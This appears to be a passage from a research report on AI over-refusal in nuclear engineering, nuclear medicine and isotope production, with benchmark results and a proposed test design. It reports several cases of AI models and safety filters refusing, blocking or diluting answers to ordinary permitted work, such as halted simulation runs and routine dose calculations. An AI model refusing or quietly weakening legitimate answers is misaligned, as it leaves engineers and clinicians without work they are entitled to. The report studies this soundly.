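Researchers now also use agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as writing a file or starting a calculation, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Zavier Ndum Ndum, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University, has built several for nuclear engineering. RADIANT-LLM searches technical documents and gives the source and page number for its answers. AutoFLUKA writes input files for FLUKA, a code that simulates radiation, then runs them and plots the results. If a simulation stops with an error, AutoFLUKA diagnoses the problem and tries to fix it. AROMA-GPT is meant to help supervise and control advanced reactors. According to Texas A&M Engineering, Ndum builds on existing models such as ChatGPT and Gemini without retraining them. A safeguard on one of these commercial models can therefore also block the tools built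 on it.

AI agents can handle serious reactor calculations. *GURU* (2026) describes a multi-agent system and compares its simulations with published experiments. The system calculated a neutron multiplication factor within 0.06% of the measured value for the first criticality of HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor.

A hypothetical example shows how a refusal could affect such a run. At six in the evening, an engineer at a small reactor company leaves an agent running to compare 40 fuel arrangements. Each takes 15 minutes of computing and five calls to the model, so the job needs ten hours and 200 calls.

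1. At nine o'clock the twelfth simulation finishes, and the agent sends the results to the model, including a table of the plutonium that has built up in the fuel.
2. A safety classifier stops the reply. The agent's software receives a response marked as a refusal, with no further action to carry out.
3. The software continues only while the model asks for another action, so it treats the refusal as the end of the job. The sample code for agents in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has this structure.
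4. A refusal doesn't count as an error, so no alarm goes off, and the computer stands idle until morning.
5. The engineer finds 12 results instead of 40 and has to work out why.

One blocked call delayed 28 simulations by a day and wasted seven hours of computing time. The cost of using the model is minor. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) puts the average cost of its agents at $0.13 to $0.82 per simulation, so at those rates the 12 finished simulations would have cost less than $10.

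Long runs also make rare refusals matter more. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in 200 calls is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A chatbot user would barely notice that rate, but it could spoil the work of nearly one night in five. But real refusals probably cluster. For example, every run that produces a plutonium table might stop at the same point until the engineer finds the cause. If the problem doesn't come back after that, the company loses a few days in total.

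The sample code is a teaching example, and a careful developer can avoid most of this loss. Anthropic advises developers to check for refusals and set up a fallback model. The run then continues, but a weaker model may do some of the steps, which is a risk in safety work. *AutoSAM* (2026), which describes an agent for a reactor safety code from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that errors in input files can make safety margins look larger than they are. If the run stops instead, the engineer at least knows that something went wrong.

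The best evidence on how often refusals stop nuclear simulations is encouraging. In *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) gave commercial agents, including Codex and Claude Code, five tasks in PHITS, a Japanese radiation code. The tasks included designing a shield for a neutron source and estimating DNA damage from protons. The agents did each task ten times, and all 50 runs finished. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of such runs could fail. None of the tasks involved uranium, plutonium or criticality.

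Wrong answers were a bigger problem than interruptions. In two of the ten shielding runs, the agent chose 26 centimetres of polyethylene instead of the correct 29 because it had left out the gamma rays that neutrons produce inside the shield. Ji and Boriskina, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a similar pattern with their own agent, which failed 29 of 86 tasks. In 25 of those failures, the simulation ran without an error but gave the wrong result, most often because the agent had set up the wrong measurement. They don't list refusals among the causes.

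Refusals interrupt agents in other fields. SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7 complained of blocks on ordinary software development and computational structural biology. An equally strict filter on nuclear topics could also block nuclear simulations.

### Barriers that would remain if no model refused

Even if AI models refused less, export controls would still limit what companies could share with them. The US rule on sharing nuclear know-how abroad, 10 CFR Part 810, also covers sharing it with foreign nationals. A company that pastes a controlled reactor design into a chatbot could therefore break the rule if foreign nationals on the AI provider's staff can read it.

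Some simulation codes are restricted too. Ndum had no access to MCNP, which is common in nuclear work but regulated, so he built his agent around FLUKA instead, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Even an AI model that never refused a request wouldn't have given him access to MCNP.

Restricted codes also leave models with fewer public examples to learn from, and their poor answers can look like over-refusal. Ji and Boriskina's results suggest that giving a model the manual can help distinguish the two. PHITS manuals and examples are scarce on the public web, and GPT-5.4 got none of 86 PHITS simulations right from a description alone. It got 28 right with the manual, and 49 when it also had an organised catalogue of the code's rules. The best agent, which could also run the code and correct its own mistakes, got 63 right. A filter that blocked the subject would probably have blocked it with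 the manual attached, so most of the original failures must have come from missing knowledge. The same is probably true of the SCALE failures at Oak Ridge, although manuals didn't solve the problem there.

Companies would still have secrets to protect. Ndum told Texas A&M Engineering that researchers can't simply give proprietary nuclear data to ChatGPT or Copilot. RADIANT-LLM helps by keeping documents on the user's own computer, but if a commercial model writes the answers, RADIANT-LLM presumably still has to send it the relevant passages.

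Licensing would also still take human work. A reactor operator must show the regulator that it can control the plant's risks and must take responsibility for them. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that AI-written material makes mistakes in this process more likely. Even without a ban, an engineer would have to check an agent's calculations before relying on them, as the two thin shields in the PHITS test show.

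These barriers limit how much a company could gain from fewer refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI could help a company with 100 tasks, but export control and secrecy prevent it from sending the data for 60 of them to an outside provider. If a commercial model refuses 5% of the other 40, the company loses two more tasks. A company that works mainly from published designs might have almost no restricted tasks, so refusals would account for a larger share of the tasks it loses.

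### A startup and a national laboratory

Large organisations have more ways to get around a refusal than small companies do. Idaho National Laboratory developed its own simulation agent, MOOSEnger, which can use a model running on local computers. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024) describes how OPG, a large Canadian power company, tested a chatbot that answers from retrieved nuclear documents. The US government, through the NNSA, also helped decide what Anthropic's nuclear classifier flags. A five-person company has no such influence and may have no lawyer to say which files it can legally upload.

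Preparing for refusals also takes much more time per person in a small company. If it takes 15 working days to add refusal checks to an agent, connect a second model and test both, that is three days per engineer in a company with five engineers, but only about a third of a day per engineer in a company with 50.

Small companies can sometimes get special arrangements with AI developers. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets any organisation with an API or enterprise account apply for each level of its looser safeguards, while individuals and people on cheaper plans can apply for only one. Under similar rules for nuclear work, a startup could apply for the same access as a national laboratory, but an independent consultant might not be able to.

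Startups probably also depend more on commercial models, which utilities and national laboratories often bar from plant-related work. A startup with looser rules can use the newest models from its first day, but is then subject to their filters. Refusals therefore probably hurt startups more relative to their size, while export control and secrecy may hold back the laboratories more.

No reactor startup or nuclear AI company seems to have complained publicly about refusals. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Trey Lauderdale said the industry can't meet its goals unless generative AI expands what its workforce can do. Lauderdale founded Atomic Canyon, an Nvidia-backed company that sells AI tools to the nuclear industry, so he has an interest in saying this, but the industry does have a shortage of engineers. If companies use AI to make up for the shortage, refusals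 will disrupt their work more, because they will have fewer people who can do it by hand.

### Can an open-weight model take over?

A company could avoid a developer's filters by running an open-weight model on its own computers. One such model did best on Yuchi and colleagues' textbook questions, but a model that can define reactivity may still be unable to build a working simulation.

*Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (Abulawi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant comparison. The researchers gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. Each task required an input file for MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulating heat, fluids and the deformation of materials. The MOOSEnger agent let the models look up examples, test their files and correct mistakes.

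| | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% | 0% |
| With MOOSEnger, all tasks | 90% | 76.5% |
| Dividing a reactor into cells for calculation | 84% | 88% |
| Permanent deformation of materials | 84% | 60% |

The agent software made far more difference than the choice of model. A startup that downloads Gemma and asks it for a simulation will get almost nothing useful, but with the right software around it, the model can do much of the simulation work. The model also fits on one data-centre graphics card, because its 31 billion parameters take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each.

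Gemma still failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, and the gap in success rates would widen over a longer project. If a study needed five correct input files and nobody fixed the mistakes, GPT-5.2 would complete it about 57% of the time (0.895⁵) and Gemma about 26% (0.765⁵), assuming independent errors.

On these figures, a company that had to choose one model should keep GPT-5.2 unless it refused more than about 15% of tasks, because

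0.895 × (1 − 0.145) ≈ 0.765.

Gemma works much better as a backup. If GPT-5.2 refused 5% of tasks and Gemma took over only those, the overall success rate would fall from 89.5% to about 88.9%. Abulawi and colleagues point out that a local model is useful where export controls prohibit outside services, so some companies may need one anyway.

These estimates assume that blocked tasks are no harder than the rest, and the test doesn't include the neutron physics and criticality problems that a filter seems most likely to block. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's best model, so the gap may have changed. An open-weight model may still refuse because of its own training, even without a filter. The backup takes over only if the software detects a refusal, so if the commercial model gives a diluted answer instead, the agent may use it.

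## What do clinicians and isotope producers lose?

When a model refuses a nuclear medicine question, the clinician usually loses a few minutes, because a colleague, a handbook or a second model can answer it. Staff dealing with an accident or working in a clinic without a physicist could lose more. Nobody seems to have measured these losses, but in a test from October 2026, a filter blocked routine medical physics calculations and displayed a notice giving cybersecurity as the reason.

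### What hospitals use the models for

Medical physicists are the hospital staff who calculate and check radiation doses. *An Australasian survey on the use of ChatGPT* (Norris, Kron and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from 101 of them in Australia and New Zealand. About 79% used language models for work, for tasks such as programming, learning and summarising research, though most did so no more than one day a week. About 82% thought the models made them more efficient, and 59% thought their work got better. Keen users may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents worked in radiotherapy or diagnostic radiology, so the survey provides little evidence about nuclear medicine departments.

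*LLMs rapidly evolving in nuclear medicine*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a literature review which found that the number of nuclear medicine tasks on which researchers had tried language models rose from 41 to 434 after 2023. Most of the models processed information.

Dose calculation is probably the most demanding of these uses. *DosimeTron* (Tzanis, Klontzas and Tzortzakakis, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.2 that calculates the dose each organ receives during a PET scan, in which a radioactive tracer reveals tumours. Hospitals usually calculate this from tables for an average body, which can be wrong by up to 40% for a particular patient. The agent simulates the radiation in the patient's own anatomy in about 32 minutes. No run failed, so GPT-5.2 apparently never refused. When the researchers deliberately gave the agent the wrong radioactive atom,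 it detected the conflict with the scan's records and used those instead.

### The calculations that a filter blocked

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that medical physicists do by hand, such as calibrating a treatment beam or finding the dose to an organ from a radioactive drug. Claude Fable 5.1 received 300 of them, and a filter blocked 15 (5%) with a notice about "violative cyber content". Another 11 answers stopped almost immediately, some after a single word, and Nusrat couldn't tell whether the filter was the cause. Nusrat resubmitted 23 affected questions, and Fable answered only one.

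Fable solved 98 of the 100 hardest calculations, so at least 24 of the 26 missing answers were to easier ones. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the blocks, which affected topics including organ doses. If the notice is accurate, neither the nuclear classifier nor the biology filter was responsible, so a hospital that persuaded Anthropic to loosen both still wouldn't have received these answers.

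None of the other 11 models declined a question. A physicist with a second account could have asked GPT-6.1 Sol the same question, and it got 99.7% of the calculations right at about half a cent per question.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions are rarer still. In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0% and 0.44% of open questions across nine languages, and none in English. The test counted only replies with no substance as refusals, so it would have missed diluted answers. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 health conversations. Most of these were about psychiatric drugs or came from clinicians asking about patient care. The very high rates come from the biology filters described earlier. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates of 8% to 99.4% on five of eight tests.

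### One kidney dose, step by step

Doctors treat some tumours of hormone-producing cells with DOTATATE, a drug that carries lutetium-177. The kidneys absorb part of the drug as they clear it, so the radiation dose they receive often limits further treatment. The inputs below are illustrative.

A patient receives 7,400 megabecquerels (MBq), a standard amount. One MBq is a million decays per second. If 3% reaches the kidneys, they start with

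7,400 × 0.03 = 222 MBq.

This activity falls for two reasons. Lutetium-177 decays with a half-life of 6.7 days, or 161 hours, and the body flushes the drug out, here with a half-life of 72.5 hours. Together they give an effective half-life of

(161 × 72.5) ÷ (161 + 72.5) ≈ 50 hours.

The total decay in the kidneys is the starting activity times the effective half-life times 1.44, a factor (1 ÷ ln 2) that comes from adding up a gradual decline:

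222 × 50 × 1.44 ≈ 16,000 MBq-hours.

Finally, each MBq-hour delivers about 0.27 milligray (mGy) to the kidneys. The gray measures absorbed energy per kilogram.

16,000 × 0.27 ≈ 4,300 mGy, or 4.3 Gy.

Published measurements are close to the example's figures. *Practical kidney dosimetry in peptide receptor radionuclide therapy using [177Lu]Lu-DOTATOC and [177Lu]Lu-DOTATATE* reports a median effective half-life of 53 hours and a median kidney dose of 0.47 Gy per 1,000 MBq, with a range of 0.20 to 1.19. The example's dose is 0.58 Gy per 1,000 MBq. Its total decay divided by the injected activity is 2.2 hours, compared with an average of 2.7 hours in *Dosimetry of [177Lu]Lu-DOTATATE in Patients with Advanced Midgut Neuroendocrine Tumors*. The 0.27 is an assumption, but a simple physics calculation gives about the same value, because fast electrons from each decay deposit roughly 0.147 MeV in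 the tissue and a pair of kidneys weighs about 310 grams.

A diluted answer would most likely leave out that last factor, which the clinician has to look up. The prescription gives the injected activity, and the patient's scans give the uptake and half-life. An answer that explains only uptake and clearance leaves clinicians with 16,000 MBq-hours, which they can't compare with a kidney limit in grays.

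That gap is at least obvious. A step missing from the middle of an answer is harder to notice, because the calculation still produces a dose even though it is wrong. The table uses a kidney limit of 23 Gy. *A Comparison of 2D and 3D Kidney Absorbed Dose Measures in Patients* gives this as the accepted threshold, but it comes from external-beam radiotherapy and may not suit lutetium.

| Calculation | Dose per treatment | Treatments that seem to fit under 23 Gy |
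|---|---|---|
| All steps | 4.3 Gy | 5 |
| Factor of 1.44 left out | 3.0 Gy | 7 |
| Clearance by the body left out | 13.9 Gy | 1 |

A doctor who relied on the second row could give seven treatments and deliver 30 Gy. A doctor who relied on the third row might stop after one treatment, and the patient would then miss most of a normal course.

Doctors sometimes use this calculation to set the treatment. In the trial reported in *Fraction-dependent dose dynamics and clinical safety in high-risk neuroblastoma treated with [177Lu]Lu-DOTATATE*, they used each patient's kidney and whole-body doses to set the size of the second injection. The median injection rose from 4,300 to 8,500 MBq, and no patient exceeded the kidney limit. But the usual course, according to *Dosimetry after peptide receptor radionuclide therapy*, is four fixed injections of 7,400 MBq. For a patient on a fixed course, an AI's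 refusal to calculate the kidney dose may make no difference.

### Is no answer safer than a wrong one?

A wrong dose stated confidently can injure a patient, so clinicians benefit when a model declines to answer because it is unsure. Older models made enough errors to justify this caution. AuntMinnie's *Can AI chatbots answer questions for patients on Lu-177 PSMA-617 therapy?* reports that experts rated ChatGPT-4's answers incorrect or only partly correct in 16 of 96 ratings, and Gemini's in 28 of 96. *Vision-language model performance on the Japanese Nuclear Medicine Board Examination* (Ito, Kato and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from early 2025, which scored between 36% and 83%. The best model answered about 90% of the text questions correctly but only 66% of those with images.

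Newer models calculate far better, at least when they are given every input. Four of the 12 models in Nusrat's test got at least 99.3% right. But their few real errors included three misplaced decimal points that made a dose ten times too large or too small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also left out the same distance correction in 19 of 20 calculations of one type. A hospital that used those results unchecked would give patients 3% to 6.5% more radiation than prescribed.

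Would the filter have caught any of this? It wasn't built to, since it judges whether a request looks dangerous and not whether the answer is right. Fable got 98.5% of its completed calculations right. At that rate, the 26 missing answers would have contained

26 × 0.015 ≈ 0.4 errors.

The physicist would have lost about 25 correct answers and avoided less than one wrong one. Sonnet's faulty doses went through without any objection.

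How often a model declines to answer because it might be wrong depends on what information it can find. Koller, Clement and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing theranostics chatbots with context-augmented large language models*, had models answer 70 questions, mostly about treatments like the lutetium one above, from a library of research papers. Gemini 1.5 left 51 unanswered, but about 28 with a better method of searching the same papers. Models without the papers often made something up. The same trade-off between giving no answer and giving a false one appears in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, where 31% of 372 replies about cancer gave no answer and 19% contained invented or incorrect information.

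Some refusals are harder to classify. In *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, GPT-4o never gave an answer for 28% of the brain images. Its responses sometimes cited ethics and sometimes said that it couldn't decide, and the reason could change when the researchers sent the same image again. The reasons had nothing to do with weapons, but a hospital might log all these cases as "refused".

A careful model could calculate the kidney dose, show every step, state that 0.27 assumes kidneys of average size, and recommend that a physicist check the result. Clinicians would then have a calculation to check, which a refusal wouldn't give them, without having to rely on an unexplained number.

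### Where a refusal matters most

A refusal matters least in routine planning with a physicist present. The physicist can do the calculation by hand or with ordinary dose software, and would have had to check the model's answer anyway.

A small clinic without a physicist has fewer alternatives. Physicists are scarce in most of the world. Nusrat cites an estimate that more than 70% of them work in North America and Europe, which have about a billion people, while the rest serve the other 6.5 billion. Such a clinic could use a model as a first check on a colleague's work. Five models in the test caught at least 96.7% of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. But they aren't good enough to be the only check. In a harder trial, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted six of 20 wrong results, all of which were missing the same correction.

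A clinic could also switch to an open-weight model. The best one that Nusrat tested in full, DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed on 11% of the calculations, compared with 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved all 60 screening questions, but testing it in full would have cost too much. If a safeguard makes a strong model refuse and a clinic without a physicist switches to a weak one, the patient may get a wrong dose.

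A single refusal could do the most harm after a spill or a misadministration, such as an injection of the wrong drug. Contamination from a spill spreads while staff look for instructions. But staff should be following a written procedure and phoning the radiation safety officer, and there seems to be no evidence on how often anyone asks a chatbot first or how long they could safely wait.

Unplanned questions with no written procedure are a more realistic worry. *Radiation safety management for stereotactic body radiation therapy incidentally concurrent with Pluvicto®* describes a patient who needed radiotherapy while still carrying lutetium-177 from another treatment. The staff searched the literature and found no safety study of that situation. They did find an average dose rate at one metre of 0.0037 microsieverts (µSv, a unit of radiation risk) per hour for each MBq in the body. If 2,000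 MBq remained, and staff doubled the rate to be safe, fifteen minutes at that distance would give

2,000 × 0.0037 × 2 × 0.25 ≈ 4 µSv.

*177 Lu-based radioligand therapy* gives Germany's limit for members of the public as 1,000 µSv a year. A model that calculates exposure against this limit may help avoid postponing a patient's session. If the model refuses because the question mentions both radioactivity and exposure, staff have to do the calculation themselves or postpone the treatment.

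Rules on sending patients home vary between countries, and models answer questions about them less accurately. The best model in Ito and colleagues' test got only six of ten questions on Japanese regulations right. For these questions, referring the clinician to the local rules is often the correct reply.

Small clinics probably lose more over a year than emergency teams, because clinics need dose calculations every week and accidents are rare. This is a judgement, as no study compares the two.

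### Isotope producers

There is almost no evidence on how over-refusal affects isotope production. At a workshop described by Almeldein and colleagues, one team tested models on ranking medical isotopes by value and by how hard they are to make, and on whether Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor could produce them. Neither that team nor the others reported any refusals. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) mentions that a language model now helps to control the Advanced Light Source, a Californian accelerator that makes X-rays for research. If an isotope plant used a similar system, a refusal could interrupt production as well as planning.

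Most production questions come up before anything is radioactive. For example, a planner might ask how much extra irradiation time is worth paying for. In the simplest case, a target reaches 50% of its maximum activity after one half-life of the product and 75% after two. Lutetium-177 has a half-life of about a week, so a second week in the reactor adds about half as much activity as the first. An overcautious AI would mention "diminishing returns" but leave out the percentages, and the planner would then spend an hour of paid time finding them in a textbook.

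Delays do more harm once an isotope has been made, because it decays. Lutetium-177 loses about 10% of its activity in a day, and fluorine-18, a common PET tracer with a half-life of 110 minutes, loses 31% in an hour. If a refused question about shielding or purity delayed a finished batch that long, the producer would have to make more or deliver less, and a hospital expecting the tracer might send patients home unscanned. No published case shows this happening, and a plant that ships fluorine-18 every morning is unlikely to depend on a chatbot to do so.

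## How can wrongful refusals and diluted answers be counted?

A team could count wrongful refusals by sending models many ordinary nuclear questions, and count diluted answers by checking each reply for the facts the user needed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for nuclear questions, and most general over-refusal tests grade a reply only as answered or refused. Biologists have built better tests, and a nuclear test could copy parts of them. The main difficulty is that models probably refuse few nuclear questions, so a grader that makes occasional mistakes can mislabel more answers as refusals than there are real refusals.

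### What the existing tests cover

According to *RefusalBench*, XSTest was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the test as saturated in *XSTest*, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. Its ten categories are deception, harassment, harmful, hate, illegal, privacy, self-harm, sexual, unethical and violence, none of which is about science. The public demonstration version, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, searches each reply for typical refusal phrases, so it would miss a diluted answer, such as a paragraph about delayed neutrons that leaves out every number.

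Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, tried to fill the scientific gap, partly because an Anthropic model wouldn't discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic. Of their 512 prompts, 86% concern controlled substances, 9% plastic recycling and 5% hazardous industrial chemicals, and none concerns reactors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts and a Mistral model refused none. Some prompts ask how to make an illegal drug stronger, which a model should refuse, so these refusal rates aren't false-positive rates.

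*FORTRESS* (2025), a national-security test, comes closer. It pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts on subjects that include nuclear and radiological weapons. But Scale Labs' leaderboard gives each model a single over-refusal score for all subjects, so it doesn't show how often a model refused the harmless nuclear prompts.

The newest measure is the Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. It combines five tests, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. The firm began with harms that are "near universally condemned" and left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. That is a sensible start, but much nuclear work falls in those omitted areas.

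The index also gives refusals more weight. Suppose that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones (an invented weighting). A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones would score 94.3, while one that refuses 95% and answers 92% would score 94.0. The stricter model would rank higher even though it refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. A reactor company choosing a model should separately check how often it answers harmless requests.

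### Two tests from biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three tiers. The most dangerous 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse to answer them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and every model should answer them. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary and cover general questions on subjects such as virology and biosafety. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the test only if the reviewers agreed.

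Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Most of the prompts they refused were borderline. A test of refusals on nuclear topics should therefore include many borderline questions as well as textbook ones.

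Small differences on 144 prompts mean little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam scored 97.2% on the harmless prompts, the lowest of 13 models. The next lowest scored 97.7%, a difference of less than one prompt.

BioTIER probably undercounts the wrongful refusals that specialists encounter, because it treats a refusal of any dual-use prompt as correct. A virologist without verified access would consider some of those refusals wrong. Marshall and colleagues suggest that BioTIER's tiers could also suit radiological topics. A nuclear version would have the same problem with criticality safety engineers, whose routine questions could easily end up in the middle, dual-use tier.

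For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used working tasks instead of questions. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, most with data files attached, and gave them to 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. GPT-5.5 refused about 44% of the tasks, although it had answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Part of the gap arises because the routine tasks contain many words like "pathogen" and, as Wintermute and colleagues concede, aren't perfectly safe. Still, a refusal test for nuclear engineering made only of short questions could miss most of the refusals a working engineer meets.

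### A nuclear test, step by step

The team would start by collecting prompts from people who need the answers. Lecturers could supply problem sheets. More questions could come from *NuclearQA* (2023), a set written by experts at three levels of difficulty, and from Yuchi and colleagues' textbook questions, if these were rewritten as open questions. Reactor companies could contribute simulation tasks with their files and error messages, and clinics could contribute dose calculations without patient details. Contributors should also include questions they decided not to send to a model.

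Each prompt should come with a public source, such as a textbook page or a clinical guideline. Wintermute and colleagues required a published work for every routine task. In a nuclear test, this rule would help keep out secret and export-controlled material and give graders a correct answer to compare responses with.

Experts would then label the prompts before any model is tested. Someone who does the work, someone who teaches it and a specialist in weapons proliferation could each independently decide whether a member of the public should get a full answer, a general one or none. The team should publish their disagreements. BioTIER's consensus rule produces clean labels by removing the prompts on which experts can't agree, but safeguards may well make most of their mistakes on those prompts. If the team records each expert's vote, it can report a false-positive rate for prompts that all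 three would answer and a separate refusal rate for the disputed ones. It also needs a small private set of prompts that every model should refuse, because otherwise a model with no safeguards would get the best score.

Some prompts should come in matched pairs that differ in one alarming word. For example, one might ask how much heat uranium fuel gives off a day after a reactor shuts down, and the other might ask the same about plutonium fuel. A student would use the same rule of thumb for both. *RefusalBench* has 47 similar sets, each of which repeats one task with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use protein as the target.

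Paired prompts can reveal a trigger word with a fairly small sample. Suppose a model is given 200 pairs and refuses nine questions only in the plutonium version and one only in the uranium version. If the word made no difference, a split at least that uneven would appear about one time in fifty. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a related check that rewords a prompt without changing its meaning and records whether the model switches between answering and refusing.

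A model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time, so the team should run each prompt a few times. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on coding tests, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Running 1,500 prompts once will usually reveal more about rare refusals than running 150 prompts ten times.

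Anyone counting refusals should test the bare model separately from the full product, because the background instructions that a product adds can change the result a great deal. *RefusalBench* tested five models with four sets of these instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

Only open-weight models can be tested without any company filter. With a commercial model, outsiders can at best record whether a filter or the model itself refused. Wintermute and colleagues identified filter blocks by each company's standard label or message. On the routine tasks, filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts and the model refused another 4%. Only 60% of attempts reached the model, so that 4% is about 7% of the attempts it could have refused. If OpenAI loosened the filter, the model would probably refuse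 some of the tasks that the filter had blocked.

Even careful testers sometimes can't tell why a model refused a question. The questions that Claude Fable 5 refused in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* included standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The testers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's published biology filter had gone far beyond its stated purpose or an undisclosed safeguard had blocked the questions.

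Every result also needs a date, because filters change. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5%, and almost all its refusals came from a filter that had blocked none before. GPT-5.5's refusals had fallen by 15 percentage points. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by at most about two points. This is encouraging for nuclear users, since Google seems to have tightened a safeguard considerably with little effect on answers to ordinary questions.

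Test prompts also go out of date. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) point out in *SSP-Bench* that newer models may have seen a public test during training. Their system writes new questions for each round, using Wikipedia articles to produce harmless ones that sound risky. A nuclear team could keep half its prompts private and replace some of them every few months, while repeating a fixed set to track changes.

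### Grading a diluted answer

In *EmoRSS* (2026), a small Llama model gave real answers to 98 of 128 harmless but emotional requests. Some of the other 30 replies contained no refusal, so counting refusals would have missed them.

Several research teams have tried finer grades than yes or no. *RefusalBench* classed 15.8% of all replies as partial, which a yes-or-no grade would have counted as answers. But it classes a reply as partial only if the reply hedges openly, so one that silently drops a number could still count as complete. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades how much of a request the reply fulfils on a four-step scale: none, a substitute, part or all. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. This rule catches diluted answers, but the refusal total doesn't show how many there were.

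A nuclear test could use five grades and a list of required facts for each prompt. Take this question: a reactor has produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year, so how much heat does its fuel still give off one day after shutdown? A common rule of thumb gives the share of full power as

0.0622 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2),

where t is the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor ran, both in seconds. Here that is

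0.0622 × (0.1030 − 0.0316) ≈ 0.0044,

and 0.44% of 3,000 MW is about 13 MW. An expert would list the facts in advance: the formula or an equivalent table, the allowance for a year of running, the result, and a note that it is approximate.

| Grade | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Complete | Gives the formula, the working and a result of about 13 MW |
| Usable with gaps | Gives "about 0.4% of full power" without the formula, so the user can find the heat on day one but not on day ten |
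| Unusable | Explains that the heat falls quickly and that cooling must continue, with no figures |
| Refused | Declines, or comes back empty |
| Rerouted | Comes from a weaker model through fallback |

A rerouted reply needs a second grade, because the weaker model may well get 13 MW. The team could record it as "rerouted, complete".

Mistakes need a separate label. A model that leaves out the allowance for running time gets 19 MW instead of 13 MW, an error unrelated to safeguards. If a reply gives no figure, one follow-up message that explains a harmless purpose, like those Zheng and colleagues simulated in *Useless but Safe?*, can help show why. If the model gives 13 MW only then, it could probably have done so the first time.

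### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most teams use another AI model to judge them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared 100 labels from such a judge with those of two people. The judge agreed with each person about 85% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 92% of the time.

Suppose a judge of that quality grades 1,000 replies to harmless nuclear questions, and the model really refused 10 of them, or 1%. If the judge is right 85% of the time about refusals and about answers alike, the number it labels as refusals is

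10 × 0.85 + 990 × 0.15 = 8.5 + 148.5 = 157.

The measured refusal rate is 15.7%, but about 95% of the responses counted as refusals are really answers. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured rate would rise only to 16.4%, and the team could easily mistake that increase for chance.

There is a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, here the share of real refusals that it recognises, and its specificity, the share of real answers that it recognises:

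true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.157 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.01.

This recovers the correct 1% only because the example assumes the specificity is known exactly. A real team would have to estimate it by checking a sample of answers by hand. With 200 checked answers, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the team could not distinguish a true rate of 1% from zero or from 8%. Reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 10,000 checked answers, so reading all 1,000 replies would be much quicker.

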